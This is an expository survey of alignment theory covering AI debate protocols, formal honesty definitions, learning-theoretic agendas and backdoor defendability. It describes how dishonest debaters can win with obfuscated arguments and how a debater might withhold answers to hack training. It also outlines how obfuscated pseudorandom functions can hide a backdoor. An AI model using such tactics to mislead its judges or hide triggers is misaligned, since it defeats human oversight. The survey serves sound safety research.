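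Melo and colleagues therefore propose building systems only from parts and operations with proven properties. Their simplest design runs the judge on every output and substitutes an approved default whenever the judge rejects it. This aligns any network that is sure to halt, but it adds running time and produces some useless answers. They add that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge.

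Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that this works only for one fixed system at a time. No algorithm can decide, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. Limiting the systems to finite hardware doesn't help, because no algorithm can confirm every true statement about all finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only narrow systems, which have stopped changing their behaviour, can have lasting certificates.

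This theorem, too, covers every way of rewriting code. It would not apply to a system that adopted a new version only with a checked proof that the version was safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such schemes and considers them to sacrifice generality, speed or exactness, so the disagreement is partly about whether a system restricted in this way should still be called general.

But today's language models are not built to be checked. Developers train them and then examine the result. Worst-case theorems don't establish how hard such networks typically are to verify. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method that computes guaranteed bounds certified up to 49% of the region and gave no verdict on 64% or more. This result covers only one tiny network and one method, but it is the kind of evidence needed to judge how hard verification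 typically is.

### Does alignment lack a language?

*Theory and AI Alignment* (Aaronson, December 2025) describes progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical. The worry is that methods supported only by experiments will stop working on a system far more capable than people. Aaronson would like to apply theorems such as IP = PSPACE, which let a weak verifier check a powerful prover, but they all require a mathematical statement to verify. Aaronson suggests that putting "this AI will be nice" into mathematics may be 90% of the problem.

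Some alignment researchers value theory for another reason. The systems that worry them most don't exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. Theoretical computer scientists are used to learning about problems they can't solve, and reductions are one of their tools. For instance, if it is hard to build a system that pursues a fixed set of human values, it should be at least as hard to build one when those values keep changing, although people dispute whether the second problem is harder.

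Others doubt that cryptography is a good model. Ciphers are short algorithms that people designed, and theorists can prove far more about them than about deep networks. Proofs also cover only part of security, since a theorem about RSA doesn't stop anyone from stealing the key. Security engineers usually look for steady improvement instead of guarantees. Defenders of theory answer that many of those engineers' best tools came from pursuing guarantees under stated assumptions.

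The doubt about deep networks mainly concerns proofs, and a definition can be useful before anyone can prove that a system meets it. The definition of unforgeability, for example, applies equally to schemes about which nobody has proved anything. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks mathematicians for such definitions, especially of an AI system's goals and beliefs. Levine treats definition as the first stage in building any AI system, before measurement, training, testing and deployment. Mistakes at that stage can survive even perfect checking. Levine gives the example of a tool that proves inequalities. A computer can confirm the tool's proof even when the proven statement is weaker than the one the mathematician wanted.

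Großmann thinks the search for a property to verify is misguided, partly because individually aligned systems can still form a harmful group. The two-component theorem doesn't resolve this objection, because it combines two parts of one system under a single φ. Systems that belong to different people may each satisfy a different φ and still cause harm together.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more hopeful. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, points out that entropy made information theory far more tractable, and AISI suspects that formalising some intuitive ideas about AI would have a similar effect. One candidate is honesty. A system can honestly give its best guess and be wrong, so honesty should be a weaker requirement than correctness. AISI tentatively proposes calling a system honest if no small circuit of a certain kind can distinguish its correct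 runs from its incorrect ones much better than chance. If such a circuit could pick out the wrong answers, the system was probably not giving its best guess. The definition resembles computational indistinguishability, but it still relies on a fact about which answers are correct, so it suits questions with a right answer better than it suits "useful" or "harmless".

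## Debate: complexity theory applied to supervising AI

People who train an AI system have to tell good answers from bad ones, which they may be unable to do for hard questions. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems see the question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and training rewards each system for winning. After training, users can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

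Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali". The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement counters the one before it, so the debate follows a single line through the huge tree of possible arguments. If both debaters argue as well as possible, its outcome is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game, without understanding the moves.

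The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and debaters who could see the whole image chose which pixels it saw. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

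### Why optimal play reaches PSPACE

To see how much a weak judge could learn from perfect debaters, replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H. It reads the question q and the debate, and outputs 1 if the debater arguing for "yes" has won. Write ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". The answer to q is "yes" if the following statement is true:

- with no debate, H(q) = 1;
- with one statement, ∃x H(q, x) = 1;
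- with a statement and a reply, ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1;
- with polynomially many statements, ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Without a debate, H can decide the problems in P. With one statement, x, H can decide the problems in NP, because x can be a solution that H checks. Each further statement allows another alternation of ∃ and ∀. With polynomially many statements, H can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

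One direction is easy, since a computer can try all possible debates one after another and reuse the same memory. For the other, a computer with S bits of memory has about 2^S possible states, so it must finish within about 2^S steps or repeat itself forever. A debater who claims that the computer ends with "yes" has to name the computer's state halfway through. The opponent picks the half it disputes, the first debater names the state in the middle of that half, and so on. After about S rounds they disagree about a single step, which H can check. A debater whose claim is true can always name the right state, but if the claim is false, the claim about at least one of the halves must also be false, and the opponent can pick that half.

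Counting primes works the same way. There are 25 primes below 100. A debater who claims there are 26 might correctly say that 15 are below 50, but then has to say that 11 are above 50, when there are 10. The opponent picks the upper half. The first debater might then correctly claim six primes from 50 to 74, but has to claim five from 75 to 99, where there are four. A few rounds later, the debater has to claim that a particular number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge can check that 91 = 7 × 13. Even for counting the primes among numbers of up to 300 digits, the debate takes only about 1,000 rounds.

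Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE needed polynomials and random numbers because its verifier faces a single prover and can't tell which part of a claim is false. In a debate, the opponent points to the false part. But the opponent has to find it first, and the theorem about debate assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

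### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions under rules like these. Some of the debaters' tricks had remedies. For example, a debater might make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Cross-examination counters this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions take at most exponential time to check.

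Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain a few errors that neither debater can locate. They give the example of RSA-2048, a public 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factors, by picking a number X and asserting that there are none below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors.

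A similar strategy worked for all the physics questions they studied. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. It argues for this subclaim, then repeats the process. After ten such steps, the chance that every subclaim is true is only about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly rests on a false subclaim, but the debater doesn't know which one.

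Honest arguments can look the same to a judge as flawed ones. They may also be long, and a single error could ruin them. In either case, one debater says that each step is very probably right, and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere. In one honest argument with about 30 claims, the debaters' largest disagreement over a claim the judge could check was whether it was 96% or nearly 100% likely to be true. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

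Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has only polynomial time, we can trust debate only for problems in MA, a class like NP except that the algorithm checking the solution may flip coins. MA is probably far smaller than PSPACE. They also believed that many important decisions have no justification short or robust enough to check this way, because experts often rely on intuitions built from long experience.

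### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept a limit of this kind and ask how little work the judge can do within it. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. IP = PSPACE is false in general for computations that consult an oracle. Its proof turns a logical formula into a polynomial, and there is no formula for a human judgement. Debate avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how the oracle reaches its answers.

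In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side must win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The simplest protocol uses cross-examination:

1. One debater writes out the whole computation that leads to its answer, including every human judgement it relies on.
2. The other names a step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step.

If the computation has T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the verifier needs the same number of human judgements however large T is. For example, a language model could draft a long contract, and people would need to read only a few sentences of it.

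Obfuscation fails here because a debater must spell out the whole argument in steps that people can check. To claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, a debater would have to write out a failed division for every candidate factor, which would take far too long. The same requirement also rules out true claims whose full justification is too long to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the method covers what people could have verified by "extremely extensive human reflection".

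People don't always agree, so a further protocol treats their answers as random. Suppose a model reviews studies on caffeine and learning, and has to exclude those with clear flaws. It gives a probability, say 3/4, that a person would call a particular study flawed. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks many people and compares the share who see a flaw with 3/4. The number of judgements needed depends on a constant K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to these probabilities. If each probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most about Kδ.

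The number of judgements grows with K² but not with T. With the constants printed in the protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgements for one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the proof language Lean to check a version with different constants. Like other asymptotic results, the theorem establishes how the number of judgements grows but doesn't give a practical figure.

### Probability estimates instead of counterarguments

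Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that examine only one branch of an argument. One system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw. It only assigns probabilities. The debate has d levels, with q subclaims at each:

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a random answer with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches its own.
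2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then supports or disputes the claim with q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution for the truth of the subclaims. The protocol draws a set of answers from this distribution and works out what they imply for the claim above.
4. If the prover said "too low", it earns the implied answer (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the earlier probability. If it said "too high", it earns the opposite amount. The estimator loses whatever the prover earns.
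5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. At the bottom, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's distribution.

For example, a prover might falsely claim that a number is prime when one of 1,000 possible divisors is a factor that neither side can find. The estimator has run the fast test, so it gives "prime" a probability of 0. The prover splits the possible divisors into ten groups and claims, for each group, that it contains no factor. The estimator replies that exactly one of these claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 0.9 probability of being true. Any set of answers drawn from this distribution implies that the number isn't prime, which agrees with the estimate of 0, so the prover earns nothing.

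The prover now picks a group and splits it into ten, and the estimator rates each smaller group at 0.99. After one more split, a single candidate remains, rated at 0.999. If the prover says the rating is too low, a person can check by trying the division. The prover will be right 999 times in 1,000 and earn 0.001 each time, but it will lose 0.999 the other time. On average it earns nothing, whereas a truthful prover would have earned the initial reward.

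The estimator could use the same strategy against a true claim. If the number is prime, the estimator can claim that one group contains a factor and give each group a 0.9 probability of containing none. Each estimate is off by only 0.1, but together they imply that the true conclusion is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, any distribution that gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε gets the conclusion wrong with probability at most ρε. This bound must hold at every step the debate might reach.

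An argument that needs all of its ten subclaims has ρ = 10, as the primality example shows. A conclusion based on a majority can have a lower ρ. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. Overturning two of the eight removes the majority, so the estimator can pick two at random and call them wrong. Each of the eight is then wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is wrong for certain, so ρ = 4.

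The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ from one level to the next. A truthful prover that catches an inconsistency late in the debate can then win back more than it lost earlier. The main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable. Then it has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
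- **Soundness.** For every strategy of the prover, stable or not, there is an estimator that holds its average earnings to at most Pr[the prover's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η can be as small as we like, though making it smaller involves a tradeoff. Suppose truthful provers nearly always have stable arguments and η is ε/ρ^(d+1). At an equilibrium where the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds as well as it can, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

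This is the corrected theorem. The June 2025 version defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its proof contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the revised paper dates from July 2026.

#### What the theorem costs

The estimator needs considerably more computing power than the prover. It is a circuit that can run the prover at every gate, and for questions of length n its size is proportional to

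q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η².

The estimator handles every combination of true and false subclaims explicitly, so the factor 2^(3q) is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The required η also shrinks as debates get deeper. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, a truthful prover is guaranteed only 1/4,096, and an η that small multiplies the estimator's size by almost 17 million. Stability does reduce the number of debates needed for training. With twelve subclaims and three levels, checking branches at random catches a single flaw about once in 1,728 debates, while a signal of size 1/ρ^d takes on the order of 64 debates if ρ = 4.

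The proof also doesn't provide a usable way to find the estimator. Its algorithm starts with equal probabilities for all answers. Whenever some test based on the prover can distinguish the estimates from the truth, the algorithm adjusts them to make that test fail. After a limited number of adjustments no such test is left, so the prover can't exploit the remaining errors. The estimates are then computationally indistinguishable from the truth by any test of this kind. But each adjustment uses the true answers, which take exponential time to compute, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the algorithm "cannot be run". AISI suspects that an exponential-time step is unavoidable and has asked for a proof or a counterexample.

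The estimator is therefore like the program that prints a collision in SHA-256. A small one exists, but the theorem doesn't show how to write it. Rogaway dealt with this problem for hash functions by proving theorems with explicit reductions, but this proof doesn't contain an explicit reduction. Developers would have to hope that training finds a good estimator.

Barnes and Christiano had asked for a way to tell honest fragile arguments from dishonest ones. The protocol does not provide this either, because it rejects both. Mathematical proofs are usually fragile in this sense, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. AISI expects most practical arguments to contain at least one unstable step, such as deciding what the question means. It also regrets the loss of counterarguments and asks whether a better protocol could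 restore them.

### Can debaters learn the right answers?

These theorems compare strategies but don't explain how a system would learn a good one. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that because debate is a training method, its theory should include learning. In their model, two debaters, a proposer and a responder, face a series of yes-or-no questions. For each question, the proposer suggests an answer, the two exchange arguments, and they hear the judge's verdict. They know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and nobody tells them the correct answers. The paper measures success by how few wrong answers the proposer suggests.

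Opposed debaters need carefully chosen goals. Suppose each tries to minimise the number of debates it loses in the worst case. The responder's worst case is a proposer who always has the right answer and an irrefutable argument, because the responder then loses every debate whatever it does. All responder strategies are therefore equally good by this standard, even never objecting. In one example, a proposer facing a responder that never objects has a one-in-four chance of starting with a wrong answer and keeping it. The problem disappears in that example if the debaters instead minimise their regret, meaning here the losses they could have avoided.

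Minimising worst-case regret can also fail. In another example, the answer to most questions is "no", but only one of two possible arguments is sure to convince the judge, and the debaters can't tell which. There is also one special question whose answer they don't know at first, but the judge's verdict reveals it whatever they argue. Cooperating debaters remember this verdict, so they make at most one mistake. Opposed debaters may give the wrong answer in half of all rounds, because the proposer can't avoid losing half its debates on the ordinary questions in the worst case. It can therefore ignore the earlier verdict and make a new guess each time the special question comes up, and still have the best possible worst-case regret.

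Lechner and colleagues conclude that cooperation deserves more attention. But the example is weaker evidence against opposition than it may seem, because a proposer that remembered the verdict would have the same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake. Opposition allows learning here, although the debaters' goal doesn't require it.

For cooperating debaters that don't randomise, the paper defines a number d from the set of possible judges and proves that d is the smallest number of mistakes any method can guarantee. This result assumes the judge never errs. If k verdicts are wrong, some problems force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, k wrong labels cause only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms.

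The proof uses a single question, asked repeatedly. Suppose d = 10 and there are 40 possible arguments. Either the answer is "no", or it is "yes" and exactly one argument convinces the judge. Each debate tries two arguments, so 20 debates settle the answer, and debaters who alternate between "yes" and "no" until then make ten mistakes. If the judge may wrongly reject the decisive argument up to five times, the debaters have to try every argument six times, and the same method makes 60 mistakes. Mistakes grow at this order under any method, though a randomised one keeps the expected number below 16kd for any set of judges.

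This result is serious for debate because human errors are unlikely to be rare accidents. Irving and colleagues had worried that people accept arguments for what they already believe. Debaters trained to win would have reason to look for such weaknesses.

### Debate and the four ingredients

The theorem for prover-estimator debate covers a well-defined class of systems, namely every prover in a chosen set, and measures the estimator's power relative to that prover. Its threshold is a fixed error rate of 5ε, averaged over some distribution of questions, whereas a cryptographer would want a negligible one. The estimator's size grows with 1/ε², so a negligible error rate would require an estimator larger than any polynomial. A low average also guarantees little about any particular question on which an error would be disastrous. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and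 colleagues, 2025) therefore claims sufficient alignment only for low-stakes settings, and only if training continues during use.

The winning condition is exact once the judge is fixed. A correct answer is one that human judgement would support if people checked the entire argument. Aaronson objected that nobody has put "this AI will be nice" into mathematics. Treating human judgement as a black box answers part of this objection, because people only have to recognise good steps, without defining "nice". But the theorems guarantee only agreement with human judgement, so a harmful plan counts as correct if people would approve it after checking every step.

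Debate has no base assumption like the hardness of factoring. Its guarantees depend on people judging simple claims well, on important questions having stable arguments, and on training reaching the equilibrium. Researchers can test these conditions on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions whose answers they don't know. Training could also fail if a debater withheld its best answers so that training never rewarded them, which AISI calls exploration hacking.

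For many questions, even the best debater can't be sure of any answer, and the theorems give no guarantee for these. AISI hopes to cover them with its tentative definition of honesty, which requires that small circuits able to call the debaters do at most O(ε) better than chance at picking out the wrong answers.

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. If a small circuit can pick out 20 answers of which 15 are wrong, reversing those 20 would raise the score to 80, so the system wasn't giving its best guess. If no small circuit can pick out wrong answers noticeably better than chance, the 30 errors count as honest. Whether they do depends on which debaters the circuits may call, because a stronger debater might recognise errors that a weaker one can't. AISI hopes that aiming for honesty would allow protocols with weaker stability conditions and smaller estimators.

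## Learning theory as a language for alignment

The theorems about debate mostly assume that training finds good strategies. Learning theory studies when an algorithm can learn from data, and how much data and time it needs.

### Learning from examples

In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The definition appears in this form in Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Let F be a class of functions that assign 0 or 1 to every n-bit string. The learner knows F, but not which function f in F it faces. It receives examples (x, f(x)), with each x drawn from a distribution D, and outputs a hypothesis h. F is efficiently PAC learnable if a single algorithm, for every f in F, every D and all ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, achieves

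Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. The probability in the formula is over a new x from the same D.

Suppose every f in F outputs 1 for numbers at or above some threshold θ and 0 below it. The learner can estimate θ as the smallest example labelled 1. It then errs only on numbers between θ and the estimate. If D gives that interval a probability above ε, all m examples must have missed it, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. With 691 examples, the error rate exceeds 1% at most about one time in a thousand.

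The definition of learnability puts its quantifiers in the same order as a security definition. A scheme is secure if one fixed algorithm withstands every efficient adversary, and a class is learnable if one fixed algorithm works for every function in it and every distribution. The thresholds differ, though. The number of examples a learner needs generally grows in proportion to 1/ε, so it can't reach a negligible error rate in polynomial time.

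The number of examples also depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold function gives 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one. For a class of VC dimension d, a method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth predicts a new label from m − 1 examples with an error probability of at most d/m.

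### What no efficient learner can learn

That method may take exponential time, and cryptography explains why no efficient method can replace it for every class. Pseudorandom functions with 128-bit keys and one output bit are an example. There are at most 2^128 of them, so their VC dimension is at most 128, and about 12,800 examples are enough to predict new values with 99% accuracy. But an efficient learner can't do noticeably better than guessing. If one could predict 60% of new values, we could use it to distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones, which no efficient algorithm can do. We would give it examples from an unknown function and test it on a fresh input. It would be right 60% of the time if the function was pseudorandom and 50% of the time if it was truly random. The learner has enough data but not enough time, like an eavesdropper who has a ciphertext that determines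 the message but can't decrypt it efficiently.

Kearns and Valiant proved that even circuits of logarithmic depth are not efficiently learnable if finding cube roots modulo N, a special case of breaking RSA, is hard. A learning guarantee therefore can't cover everything an efficient program might compute. In an interview with Petillo, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that neural networks provably fail to learn some other neural networks, yet usually succeed on real problems. The real world presumably has some property that makes it learnable, but nobody has described that property mathematically.

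### Regret

A PAC learner only observes data, whereas an agent's actions affect what happens next and what it learns. For agents, theorists usually measure regret, the gap between the reward a learner collects over T rounds and the reward the best policy for its true environment would have collected. A learner succeeds on a class of environments if its regret grows more slowly than T in every one. If regret is √T, for example, it is 100 units of reward after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

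*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) explains why requiring regret to grow "more slowly than T" is too weak when running time matters. A learner that needs exponential time could postpone its computation until enough rounds have passed for the running time to be polynomial in T. It would then count as efficient despite having learned nothing for an exponentially long time. The paper therefore requires regret below T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the size of the problem, for some fixed α > 0.

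A regret bound specifies a class of systems and a threshold, but it takes the reward as given. It guarantees alignment only if the reward measures what the user wants.

### Kosoy's agenda

Since 2018 Kosoy has pursued what she calls the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme to develop a mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that learn a model of an unfamiliar world and use it to make long-term plans. The theory should let researchers prove that a design is aligned under stated assumptions, or at least support that claim with precise conjectures, as cryptographers support claims of security with conjectures about complexity. People would still have to check the assumptions.

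The starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program can simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, and it has no regret bound, for reasons that would affect any agent designed for so many environments.

#### Traps

Suppose an agent must make a single, irreversible choice between actions A and B. In one environment, A leads to a reward of −1 in every later round and B to +1. In another, the rewards are reversed.

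A policy that chooses A with probability p has regret 2pT in the first environment and 2(1 − p)T in the second. These add up to 2T, so the regret is at least T in one of the environments. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent can only find out which environment it is in by making the choice.

Most regret bounds cover only environments in which every mistake is reversible, which excludes the cases that matter most for alignment. Kosoy has proposed that the agent sometimes hand control to a human advisor and learn from the advisor which actions are safe. One critic objected that an advisor who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't judge the steps of a plan to build one. Kosoy answered that the advisor could keep a diary of their reasoning, and that an agent trained to act like the advisor would have to write such explanations too. The proposal then depends on the diary being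 accurate and complete enough for the advisor to rely on.

#### Passwords

Ruling out traps is not enough. For example, an agent might face a terminal that accepts an n-bit password, one bit at a time. A wrong password returns the agent to the start, and the right one lets it collect a reward of 1 per round indefinitely.

This environment is simple by the usual measures. Its description takes about n bits, and an agent who knows the password never needs more than about n steps to reach the reward. Yet no regret bound can be polynomial in these two numbers, because an agent who doesn't know the password has to try about half of the 2^n possibilities on average. For n = 64, that would take almost 300 years at a billion attempts per second. Until then the agent earns nothing, and its regret grows by 1 in nearly every round when the best policy would have been collecting the reward.

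Kosoy suggests separating the structure of an environment, which an agent should learn, from random facts such as the password, which nobody could infer. The regret bound could then grow exponentially with the number of random bits but only polynomially with the amount of structure, though nobody has yet proved this.

#### A world larger than the learner

The third obstacle is non-realisability, which means the true environment isn't among the learner's hypotheses. An agent can only work with hypotheses simple enough for it to compute, but the world contains the agent itself and others like it. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation finishes.

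The usual remedy is to compare the learner with the best strategy in some fixed class, whatever the environment. Kosoy and Pathak note that this works in simple settings but usually takes too much data when actions have lasting effects. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed hypotheses that describe the environment only partly. A learner repeatedly chooses among options. Each hypothesis gives, for every option, a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks from the set in each round. Regret is then

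R = T × V − (expected total reward),

where V is the best reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee.

Say one option gives an average reward between 0.3 and 0.9, and another between 0.5 and 0.6. Then V is 0.5. A learner that gets 0.5 per round has no regret, even if the first option would have given 0.9 every time. The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary regret bound, but it holds in a world that the learner can't fully describe.

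Kosoy proved that regret of order √T is achievable for a large class of these problems. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the approach to settings that include a simple form of reinforcement learning, where actions affect later rounds. Neither result came with an efficient algorithm.

Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case, in which the options and the outcomes each form a ball and unknown linear equations connect an option to its average outcome. The learner keeps a region of outcomes it has reason to expect. It picks the option that looks best in the worst case, with a penalty for outcomes outside the region, and plays it until the average outcome is too far outside. Then it enlarges the region and chooses again. Each enlargement at least doubles a measure of the region's size, so only about log T of them can happen. The total regret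 is at most about

λ log T + T/λ,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Choosing λ = √T makes both terms about √T, apart from the logarithm.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard. If the outcomes form a simplex (the counterpart of a triangle in higher dimensions) instead of a ball, even someone who knows the true hypothesis can't efficiently find the best option. In another example, finding the best option is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. Kosoy and Pathak call their result a small step. It covers repeated choices without lasting consequences, so it doesn't address traps.

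#### Caring about things one never sees

AIXI's reward depends only on what it observes, but people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. A reward based on observations d can approximate the true value U(x) of a state of the world x by its expected value, U′(d) = E[U(x) | d], which averages over all the worlds that could have produced d. If official reports of malaria cases are accurate in nine of ten possible worlds, an agent can score well on U′ and still do badly in the tenth, which might be the real one. Agents with different sensors also have different observations, so U′ cannot express that an AI and its user want the same thing.

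For an AI to learn its user's values, the user's behaviour must also reveal them. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't do this, because any behaviour is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. Kosoy thinks a preference for simple explanations can rule out such goals, and conjectured conditions under which a policy determines its goal. A reader pointed out that a policy can stay optimal even if its goal assigns different values to outcomes the policy never brings about. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and suggested repairs. Without a result showing when a policy determines its goal, the agenda lacks an exact winning condition for alignment.

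### Objections to the agenda

Some critics doubt that intelligence has a simple theory, because human abilities might be a large collection of tricks, each of which helps a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. Kosoy replies that evolution selected people for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can design rockets. This is good evidence against the idea that each trick works for only one task, but broad tricks might also have carried over to designing rockets.

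The theory also doesn't cover the systems that companies build. Kosoy told Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical account of why deep learning works, and she hopes to add one to the theory when it exists. Until then she prefers a general theory, because future systems may use other algorithms and the theory has to cover the people whose values an AI should learn. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, another part of the institute's research agenda, calls for guarantees for agents that can run on real hardware. One of its open problems is to find a language for describing environments in which both planning and regret are computable in time polynomial in the length of the description.

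The agenda may also run out of time. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* describes a team of two that spent about $400,000 in a year, and the appeal for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing. Kosoy told Petillo that dangerous AI was probably several decades away, which now looks optimistic. Some readers would rather rely on AI systems to automate alignment research. Defenders of the agenda answer that somebody has to decide which problems those systems should solve. Kosoy and Pathak's paper gives this answer some support. They posed the problem and, mostly by themselves, proved a regret bound of T^(2/3). The AI model GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved it to √T, which lowers the bound over a million rounds from about 10,000 to about 1,000.

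### Backdoors as a security game

Christiano and colleagues used learning theory to state a narrower definition. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the trigger. Their game between an attacker and a defender concerns a class F of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and a function f in F.
2. The challenger draws a trigger x* at random from D.
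3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* in F. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender may read the function's full description but can't see the other function.

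The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on a single string. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose f to output 1 only on x*, and f* to output 1 only on another random string. In both cases, the defender would see a random function from F and an unrelated random input, so it could only guess.

This definition has all four ingredients. It covers every attacker who follows the rules, δ is the tolerable chance of failure, the winning condition is exact, and the main negative result rests on standard cryptographic assumptions. It also needs no definition of good behaviour, because the attacker's only task is to make f* differ from f.

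#### Defending by learning

For a defender with unlimited time, the best achievable confidence depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d. It is either one half or 1 minus an amount proportional to dε, whichever is larger.

The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and gives them to a learner, which predicts the label of the suspicious input. With probability at least about four fifths, f and f* agree on every input in the sample. The learner then sees only labels that agree with f, so its prediction is probably f's answer, and a backdoored function will disagree with that prediction. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If d = 10 and ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and enough votes reduce the chance of failure to about 0.015%.

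When ε is as large as 1/d, the defence fails, because the attacker can make D uniform over d inputs on which F allows every pattern of labels, then flip the label of one of them. F allows the new pattern too, so the defender cannot tell from the labels that one was flipped.

An efficient PAC learner can make the prediction in polynomial time, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, provided ε is below a suitable polynomial bound. The converse is false, at least when programs have access to a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample using a class of 2^n functions that look random and unrelated. No efficient learner can predict them, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid f*.

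#### Where defence fails

Polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour was rewritten. In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed one from well-studied assumptions.

The attacker lets f be an obfuscated pseudorandom function with key K. After learning x*, it "punctures" K to get a key that works everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the value there. It then lets f* be an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key and has the wrong answer for x* built in.

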